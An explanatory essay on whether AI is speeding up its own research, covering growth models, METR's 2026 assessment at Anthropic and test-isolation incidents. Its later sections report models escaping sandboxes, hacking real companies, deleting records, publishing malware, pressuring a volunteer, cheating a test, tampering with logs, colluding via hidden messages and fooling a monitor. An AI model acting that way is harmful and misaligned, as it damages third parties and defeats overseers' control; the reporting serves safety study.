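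Ho and Whitfill also tried measuring research effort directly, using figures for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. OpenAI's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency across the field roughly tripled each year. They gave computing two-thirds of the weight because they thought it accounted for about two-thirds of the spending. By this measure, research effort grew slightly faster than efficiency, so the ratio is just below 1. This method has a similar weakness to counting papers, because OpenAI also uses ideas from academic research. If academic effort grew more slowly than OpenAI's, including it would raise the ratio.

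### When research runs short of computing power

An AI system that improves software can supply more researchers, but it can't directly supply the chips they need for experiments. Ho and Whitfill considered a model in which extra researchers still help without extra computers, but help less. If computing has two-thirds of the weight, doubling the researchers alone raises research effort by 26%. That weighting cuts each of their estimated ratios to a third of its previous value, which puts them all below 1. If experiments are indispensable, research effort can't grow much faster than computing power, and the loop won't explode however high the ratio was.

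One of the main questions is therefore how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to answer it by studying how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to changes in the relative prices of research staff and computing from 2014 to 2024. If laboratories readily switch to whichever becomes cheaper, one can probably replace the other. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

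Laboratories use a lot of computing for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on final training runs. But a company with plenty of chips will find uses for them, so this doesn't show how much researchers could achieve with fewer. Another study they cite, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, is stronger evidence for a bottleneck. It found that software improvements had helped large models more than small ones. If some of the best new ideas only work on very large systems, better software won't be enough without more computers to run it on.

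*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that data might also be a bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most improvements credited to better algorithms really come from better data. AI might help by designing new training tasks, but filtering existing text more carefully seems to give only a one-time boost.

### Loops through chips and money

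AI could also relieve the shortage of computers by designing better chips, helping to make more of them, or earning the money to buy them. Davidson's 2023 model already included hardware research, growing spending on computing, and the effects of automating only part of the work. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough probabilities, based on judgement rather than measurement, that each feedback loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself: about 50% for better software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips.

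Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combine the loops in one mathematical model. Research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for further research. Growth becomes explosive if the combined loops are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if no single loop is. In one simulation based on trends in AI progress, AI automated all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, which produced a singularity within six years. They found that bottlenecks did not change the result if AI automated further tasks quickly enough.

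Real generation times can't shrink to zero, so the infinity in this simulation is best read as very rapid growth, and the six-year figure as a rough guide to when that growth might come. The model still shows that a software ratio below 1 doesn't rule out acceleration.

However, the loops that Forethought considers most likely to sustain acceleration are also the slowest. Developers can change software in days, but a chip factory takes years to build, and outsiders can see and regulate it. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. An acceleration that depended on factories and power stations would give people more time to revise constraints than one entirely in software.

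### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" in their calculations because people define it so differently. They ask whether AI progress has reached self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that it would keep speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or computers for training. Their answer depends on multiplying three numbers:

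| What the number measures | Their estimate | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| How much research effort improves software efficiency | 1 | Both have roughly tripled each year |
| How much efficiency improves capability | 6.5 | Test scores of models trained with different amounts of computing |
| How much capability adds to research effort | Unknown | Nobody has measured it directly |

If the product is greater than 1, the acceleration sustains itself. For that, the unknown number has to be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, is the measure of capability, and each extra point on it has to raise research productivity by about 15%. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points, which at 15% a point would roughly double research productivity. That is just enough to double efficiency again in the same time.

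Cunningham and colleagues estimated how close AI is to this threshold by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies from early 2025 did not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that it made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. Cunningham's team thinks the staff very probably overestimated the gain, and so concludes that the loop was not yet self-sustaining, though it seemed to be getting stronger.

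This conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. They used an estimate that software efficiency triples each year, but also list one in which it rises tenfold. With that estimate, the same formula gives a threshold of about 7% a point, which the loop would already have passed. But if AI had only doubled the staff's productivity, the gain would be about 4% a point, below either threshold. The figures are also averages over more than a year, so they could hide a recent rise.

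Two of the researchers behind the paper discussed these uncertainties in a July 2026 note for METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI models (METR, 2026). They identify the link from capability to faster algorithmic progress as the most uncertain part of the loop. They list several reasons why an acceleration might not last, but they find none of the evidence overwhelming and don't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

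Cunningham and colleagues also explain how an acceleration could be real but limited. If AI could improve only some parts of the training process, the rest would become a bottleneck of the kind Thorstad described. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall until AI learned to improve those parts too. They expect such spurts because AI is likely to be better at some kinds of research than others.

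The acceleration might also be confined to tasks where a computer can easily check the answer, such as programming and mathematics. The wider economy might then change much more slowly than the test scores, and technical barriers could become obsolete while human oversight still worked fairly well.

### When the possible changes run out

Even with plenty of computing power, a system that keeps revising its own work can run out of useful changes. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) show this with a short proof in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*. Suppose every round of revision raises a quality score that can't go above 1. If the score starts at 0.4, the later gains together can't exceed 0.6, so they must eventually shrink towards zero. The same happens if the changes available to the system set a lower ceiling. The system can get past that ceiling only if the set of possible changes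 keeps growing, and even then progress will level off if the new changes bring smaller and smaller gains.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues apply this to coding agents, which consist of a trained model and a scaffold (the tools, tests and instructions around it). An agent might write a script that lets it test changes it couldn't check before, then use the script in later rounds to make new kinds of improvement without anyone retraining the model. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved in much the same way. They assume that an unchanged model eventually limits how far the agent can improve, but progress toward that limit need not be steady. They warn that developers usually schedule safety assessments around training, so an agent could rewrite its scaffold between assessments without anyone examining the result.

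Their evidence is suggestive. They gave agents based on two Claude models four rounds to fix each of 55 real software problems, and the gain from each extra round shrank towards zero. In 401 software development sessions, the amount of code changed also fell from one saved version to the next. But they found the same decline in 9,395 sessions from before programmers had AI tools, so the decline may have nothing to do with the limits of AI. They propose an experiment that keeps the model fixed and adds new tools one at a time, but they haven't run it.

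Adding more agents didn't solve the problem either. Choosing the best answer from a group can't exceed the ceiling of its best member. A majority vote could do better if the agents failed on different problems, but most of the 30 agents tested failed on the same 23 of the 55 problems. All 30 came from one family of models, so a more varied group might do better. The result supports the earlier worry that a thousand copies of one reviewer would tend to miss the same faults.

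A ceiling is reassuring only if it is low enough, and the proof doesn't show where it is. The system might level off far above the ability people had in mind when they designed its constraints. A score with a fixed maximum can also make large changes look small. If a system's success rate rises from 99% to 99.9%, its score goes up by less than one point, but its failures become ten times rarer. A supervisor who relied on seeing a mistake about once every hundred attempts would now have to wait for about a thousand. Ord points out that as reliability approaches 100%, the average time between failures can rise towards infinity.

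## 2026: measurements of AI speeding up AI research

The number missing from the calculations by Cunningham and colleagues was how much a more capable AI system adds to the research that produces the next one. AI companies hold most of the data that could provide it. In 2026 Anthropic published some of its own figures, then let an outside group examine many more.

### Counting code

*When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, reports that the company's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into its shared software by May. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

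Anthropic said the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. A line of code may be clumsy or unnecessary, and some of the extra lines came from jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes for one class of errors, and the engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful, but they didn't bring the next model four years closer, because nobody would have spent that time on them.

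Research also involves much more than writing code. If a researcher spent half her time on code and AI made her coding eight times as fast, she would work only about 1.8 times as fast overall. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues for a somewhat larger effect, though some of his colleagues disagree. He calculates that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output under all the standard economic models he tried.

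In an October securities filing, Anthropic reported that code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. This count and the earlier one may use different definitions, but if code were a good measure of progress, research would have become more than five times as productive in a single quarter. No other evidence from those months suggests so large a gain.

Anthropic also tries to measure research skill more directly by giving each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the program run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic sets the goal and the scoring in advance, so the test covers carrying out research but not deciding what to research.

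To test judgement, the company found 129 moments in real sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. For the best model five months earlier, the figure was 51%. The test was easier for the models because it used only moments when the researcher had chosen badly. In 127 other moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions came out better only about 20% of the time.

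In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. This estimate bears more directly on premise 2 than a count of lines of code does. However, Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, and people still supervised the work Claude led.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

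The most thorough measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, METR's staff had access to test scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing, and internal surveys. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff.

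Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very unsure of this estimate and would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

The main publishable evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

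That interval comes from one way of doing the calculation. Bot Mutiny reports that other choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests the estimate may be lower with all developers included because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or because Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

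Anyone who looked only at released models could easily have missed the change. The technical document for an earlier model, Haiku 5.5, put the acceleration at 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. The blogger Zvi adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone would also fit a single jump at Mythos followed by the old rate of progress. A government that relied on public models to decide when to revise its rules would have been using outdated evidence.

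METR thinks its estimate could be too high or too low. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress in general. Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, in which case some of the acceleration is a return to normal. The estimate could be too low because some growth rates had risen again shortly before the assessment ended, and because the index has at times risen more slowly than the models' effects on the world.

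### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

The doubling is evidence for a self-improvement loop only if AI caused it. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, and stressed how uncertain this was.

The published part of the reasoning works mostly by elimination. METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, so something else must have changed. Interviews and surveys were consistent with AI having doubled the pace. Other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, so the 80% describes the situation a year later, not the whole year's progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the team's reasons for giving AI so large a share. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the full version.

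Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures for their own work. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, those using its best internal model estimated that it made them about twelve times as productive. That was double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

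People can also be badly wrong about their own speed. In a 2025 METR trial, sixteen experienced programmers did their usual tasks, each randomly assigned to be done with or without AI tools. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?* (the title asks whether AI really makes coding faster) reports that the programmers took 19% longer with AI but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. Those tools were far weaker than today's, so the slowdown is out of date, but the gap between belief and measurement is a better reason to distrust the polls.

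Twelvefold is still less absurd than it sounds. Cotra works out how much faster researchers would have to be for AI to double overall progress:

1. Progress comes from better software and from more computing power for training. If each used to supply half of it, and computing grows no faster than before, software progress has to triple for the total to double. Cotra allows for a two- to threefold rise.
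2. Better software requires researchers and also computers for their experiments. In a simple model that gives these equal weight, and with no extra computers, doubling software progress takes four times as much research labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra guesses that the figure is about ten.

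She uses "ten" to mean that each researcher can do everything ten times as fast, which is worth more than having ten times as many researchers. The estimate is very uncertain, as she says, and it assumes that AI caused the acceleration. It shows that the polls and the doubling are compatible, but it doesn't confirm either.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, questions whether researchers had no extra computing power. Researchers who work faster have more ideas to test, so Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to give them more of it for experiments. METR's finding about computing power concerned training runs, which are a separate use. Tadepalli takes software progress to be proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. Tripling progress with the same computing power would require more than seven times the labour. If computing power and labour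 rose together, each would only have to triple. He concludes that in that case AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

If Tadepalli is right, the self-improvement loop is easier to constrain than one would infer from METR's 80% figure, because outsiders can count and restrict computers much more easily than ideas. He thinks his result supports rules that limit computing for research.

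### What readers cannot check

In return for giving METR access, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR saw no sign that a shortage of computing, data or new algorithms would prevent further progress over the next twelve months. But it has little confidence in this conclusion, and it changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times as more information arrived. Anthropic also removed the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers can't judge the question for themselves.

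Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, and the second is a problem for anyone trying to keep constraints up to date, because publishing evidence of how fast AI is progressing could speed it up.

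Critics can also point to commercial interest. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and investors may well pay more for them if the company's product helps improve itself. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, it accepts free access and usage from them. It also needs their permission to do this kind of work.

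In the clearest discrepancy, however, the public report appears to understate the speed-up. Anthropic's public risk report in August acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes the private version, which put the central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and thought the public version understated the acceleration. Anthropic's safety policy sets its threshold for "dramatic" acceleration at roughly twice the earlier rate, so the company had a reason to report less than 2 as well as reasons to report more. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold.

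### OpenAI's figures and a public contest

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, lists the pretraining losses of the company's models since 2022. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict a large body of text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while the newest models are below 0.8.

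In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR calculated that pretraining loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size and training, would suggest a slowdown.

Much of the sevenfold speed-up comes from the slow years in the comparison, which make it look much more dramatic than METR's doubling. Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, because nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training. He also reports Ord's concern that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that the company attributes the acceleration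 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to AI. The figures are therefore good evidence that progress has sped up at a second company, but much weaker evidence of a self-improvement loop.

In an August study listed among METR's *Notes*, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined public records of discoveries in computer security, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had raised the rate of discovery. These public records avoid the problem of redaction, but they cover only what people choose to publish, so they could miss the algorithms that matter most to an AI company.

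The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test that METR also ran, based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Over 82 steps, the volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, and METR estimated that each 1% improvement took about 16 hours of human work, worth about $2,500. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a version that was already very fast. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models turned out to be noise. By METR's estimate, people would have gained about 4% for $10,000.

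Both companies have since released stronger models, so the result may already be out of date. But it fits METR's interviews, in which Anthropic's staff said that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would become more important soon.

### Whether the loop sustains itself

"Self-improvement" is an odd name for what METR found, because it is unclear what the "self" is. People at Anthropic still chose most of the problems and decided which results to trust, while one version of Claude helped them build another. If anything was improving itself, it was a company that included AI systems. But Drexler's account of automated research suggests that the gains can compound without a single machine rewriting its own code.

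The choice of benchmarks is a more serious problem. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that most benchmarks use self-contained tasks with easily verified answers, whereas people at work often have to find out what needs doing and may disagree about whether it was done well. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% reliability grew much more slowly than well-known forecasts had predicted.

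If Naam is right, a doubling on well-specified tasks may mean a much smaller gain in research as a whole. That would be less reassuring about whether constraints will hold, because breaking into a computer system is also a well-specified task, and success is easy to check.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three links and asks what the doubling shows about each. First, a better model has to provide more research labour, and he now thinks this link is much stronger than he used to. Second, the extra labour has to be useful without a matching increase in computing. A doubling rules out the view that a shortage of computing would have stopped progress by now, though the shortage could still come later. Third, the extra research has to produce a better model. Some of the recent progress happened because AI became easier to improve, for instance through reinforcement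 learning. Davidson takes this as evidence that the third link is stronger than he had thought, though only slightly if most of the acceleration came from AI's added labour. He concludes that full automation of AI research is much closer than he had thought, but only moderately more likely to lead to an intelligence explosion.

AI can speed up research without starting a self-sustaining loop of improvement. If AI assistance doubled a laboratory's pace but never got any better, the laboratory would keep the faster pace for a while, then slow down as ideas became harder to find. The loop sustains itself only if the help from AI grows fast enough to offset this slowdown, which corresponds to a returns exponent of at least 1 in the growth equation. One year of faster progress can't show that the help is growing this fast, particularly when Anthropic was still adding computers throughout the year.

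Several forecasters expect the acceleration to continue anyway. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the project's forecaster with the earliest prediction had given only a 50% chance that such AI would arrive before 2029. The project's forecasters also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They relied mainly on an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory, so their forecast adds little independent support to METR's finding. Cotra's extrapolation, which she calls naive, reaches superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

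### Whether the checks have sped up too

Faster progress strengthens the speed claim only if safety checks have not sped up by as much. METR measured how quickly capabilities were growing, but there seems to be no comparable figure for safety evaluation. The best substitute is a set of dates from 2026. Anthropic trained three models that it has not released, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, while the company and METR were assessing the risks of the models that existed in July:

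| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| July | Model 2 finished training |
| 15 July | The period covered by Anthropic's risk report ended |
| 14 August | Anthropic published the report |
| August to September | Model 3 finished training |
| September to October | Model 4 finished training |
| 5 November | METR published its review of the report's section on automated research |

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out sixteen weeks after the period it covered, when two newer models had already finished training. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought that they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by then. The public got this warning late, although METR's staff knew a good deal about the newer models before November, and the dates don't rule out that someone had checked them.

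An earlier review took about as long. Anthropic dated its previous risk report February 2026, and METR (2026) published a review of the same section on 8 May. The review found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. These two reviews give no sign that outside review is getting faster, but two are too few to establish a trend, and the second was part of a much larger investigation.

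Testing has also become harder as the models have improved. METR estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, where length means how long the task would take a skilled person. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that the estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, with a confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. A test can't measure a model precisely once the model can do nearly every task in it, and writing harder tasks takes time.

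Some models can also tell when they are being tested. In November, METR researchers reported using AI agents to explore 19 tests of alignment and 36 of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like bait. That makes good results on alignment tests less reassuring. Pachocki expects current methods of auditing alignment to get worse. He thinks AI will help with safety work, but probably not enough to match the full potential acceleration in pretraining.

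His loss figures suggest another difficulty for test writers, who may not know which abilities to test for. After an upgrade, one OpenAI model began to solve long-standing problems in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, and nobody had known beforehand that this ability would appear at that loss. He expects more abilities to emerge between 0.7 and 0.68, and says that OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

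Faster testing would not help if a safeguard isn't running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in Anthropic's protection against people seeking help with biological weapons. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, longer than the company took to train several generations of models.

There is some evidence that AI can speed up safety work. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open problem of how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Scores ranged from 0%, the weak supervisor's own performance, to 100%, the performance of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours of work, which cost about $18,000. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly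 to full-sized models.

Anthropic also has Claude check proposed changes to its code. The company found that these checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of claude.ai. People still review code too, and there is now so much of it that their reviews have become a bottleneck.

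## 2026: breaches of test isolation and proposals to limit self-improvement

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies discovered that their models had broken into real computer systems during tests of the models' hacking skills. Companies run such tests to learn how much harm a model could do, so they usually switch off the public version's safeguards. They instead confine the model to computers that should have no open connection to the internet.

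### Tests left connected to the internet

Most of the cases resulted from a mistake in exercises set by Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers. In these exercises, a model had to break into a fictional organisation's computer and find a hidden piece of text. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the set-up had mistakenly left the internet available. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular informed all four developers in late July.

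The public found out more gradually. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) came first, on 30 July, and described how Claude models had got into the systems of three organisations. OpenAI followed on 4 August. One of its models had broken into a real website with the same name as the fictional target, according to Hamit's *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (2026). The next day Meta disclosed that a model had exploited a flaw in another company's service, The Straits Times reports in *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*. Google confirmed only on 18 September that its model Gemini had reached the systems of three companies. Google said it had stayed silent because the model had stopped before finishing in all three cases, according to Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security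 test*.

Constantin argues that four companies separately losing control of four models would show what the models can do, whereas one badly configured test points to a problem with managing a supplier. That seems right as far as confinement goes, because an escape through a badly configured test doesn't show how well a properly configured one would contain the model.

The cases are better evidence about built-in rules, because the models' training was almost the only remaining restraint. Training worked for Gemini, if Google's account is right, and much less well for Claude. One Claude model recognised that its target was a real company, assumed it was part of the exercise, copied user data in bulk and deleted records. Another stopped once it worked out that its surroundings were real, but usually continued when researchers reran it from earlier points. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5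 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed the software, and the model used what it learned from one of them to get into a security company's database.

Anthropic at first called these cases something close to operational failures, largely because Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation. The company withdrew that explanation in September. It had restarted the model partway through the test with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model then acknowledged more often that it might cause harm, but it behaved much as before and gave up only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies that saw the same evidence without the task's history were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Anthropic decided that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and admitted that it should not have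 made strong claims about the model's beliefs based on its statements.

This complicates human oversight, which increasingly depends on reading a model's written reasoning. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led the monitor, itself an AI system, to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Other monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour.

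In a simulated copy of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Behaviour therefore doesn't have to get worse with each generation. But the newer models took such actions only after stating that the test was a simulation, so the figures may not predict what they would do on the real internet.

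Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model tried to get malicious code into a real software project and invented people to pressure the volunteer who ran it, but the attempt failed. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the model often continued even when testers told it that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. When Anthropic replayed the test from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

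### Isolation that the models overcame

OpenAI had a more serious case, which became public before any of the others. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was training research models in May and June that it didn't intend to release. Many agents, each a copy of a model, worked on separate tasks, and OpenAI had tried to isolate most of them from the internet and from one another. The agents found a way to leave each other messages in a shared software service, and then to reach the internet through it.

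In July, agents taking a very difficult hacking test went looking for its answers. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, where they took control of servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also got into someone's application on another cloud service and part of OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI had tested the isolation beforehand, but the agents got through it by combining flaws that nobody had known about.

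The agents seem to have been trying to pass the test, not to gain freedom for its own sake. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up. Many had obtained the right answer by cheating days earlier, but had read online that the scoring would also check how they found it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so most of the break-in could not have improved their scores.

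Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat that worked on the whole test. They then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it, and tried to tamper with the logs. *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (Axios, 2026) reports that only a handful of the agents considered alerting OpenAI, and none did.

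Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others from moving private data. This is a weak form of the mutual restraint that Peterson and colleagues hoped for. They wanted it among systems with different owners and aims, but most of these agents were copies of one model pursuing the same test scores. An agent that quit without alerting anyone also left the others free to continue.

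The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files and 1,300 transcripts to review, so they relied heavily on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the break-in. They don't think that agent deceived them, but Cotra, one of the three investigators, told Axios there was no way to confirm this (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026). They also focused on a single week, although the trouble had begun in May.

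### How far the incidents support the argument

These incidents did not require an intelligence explosion. No model had designed its successor, and a patient human intruder could in principle have used the same flaws. The incidents therefore support the modest claim that constraints on AI are imperfect and companies sometimes fail to apply the ones they have. OpenAI had monitors that would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It also found that the instructions and software around the public version of ChatGPT could make such behaviour over a hundred times less frequent.

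OpenAI was slow to respond. An agent first accessed the internet without permission on 26 May, and somebody at the company noticed disallowed internet access that month. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. In early July the agents' activity crashed the shared service, and security staff happened to erase the message board when they rebuilt it. They didn't yet understand what the board meant, so the tests resumed, and by 8 July the agents had a new one. The alert that led OpenAI to uncover the agents' activity came on 19 July, 54 days after the first unauthorised connection.

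The speed claim is that responses are slow and that the technology changes in the meantime. There is a little evidence for the second part too. OpenAI found that agents contacted one another without permission increasingly often during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible. Ordinary training was reinforcing this behavior while the early warnings went unanswered. But this falls well short of the speed claim, because the gains did not make further gains come faster.

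Faster development could still make such failures more common. According to the Japanese publisher ITmedia, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a September post called *We Must Pace the Frontier* that rapid retraining puts more strain on isolation, monitoring and the management of training environments, and so leaves more room for mistakes. The risk could rise even if the models became no more capable. For example, if each new test environment had a 1% chance of a serious mistake, a company that set up 50 a year would have about a 39% chance of at least one such mistake, and a company that set up 200 would have about an 87% chance.

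People found these failures and responded to them, which is some evidence that constraints can improve after they fail. OpenAI now requires monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning when they use tools in training and tests. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Anthropic has strengthened its monitoring, added tests for the behaviour it missed and set requirements for outside testers. But its first search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts, missed a fourth case from January. A later search of about 481 million found no others as bad.

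Cotra calls relying on better isolation alone a "losing battle". She predicts that if agents in six months have the same motives but are much more capable, they will find holes that today's agents can't. She would rather stop training from producing models inclined to cheat. Her prediction is plausible, but the incidents can't confirm it, because they show how one group of models behaved against defences that the companies have since changed. One test would be whether the new defences hold against models from 2027.

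### Calls for an option to pause

The other way to limit self-improvement is to restrain the people who build the systems. Vinge thought competition would defeat any such attempt. In 2026, some of the competing developers began to ask for restraint.

In June, Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause the development of the most advanced AI. It expected to use that option if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A company could pause alone immediately, but Anthropic thought this would mostly change who was in front. A useful pause would need several laboratories in more than one country, and agreed rules for when it starts, when it ends and who decides. Each laboratory would also need a way to confirm that the others had stopped, which is difficult because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo and the computers it needs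 have many other uses. Anthropic noted that earlier arms-control agreements took decades to build.

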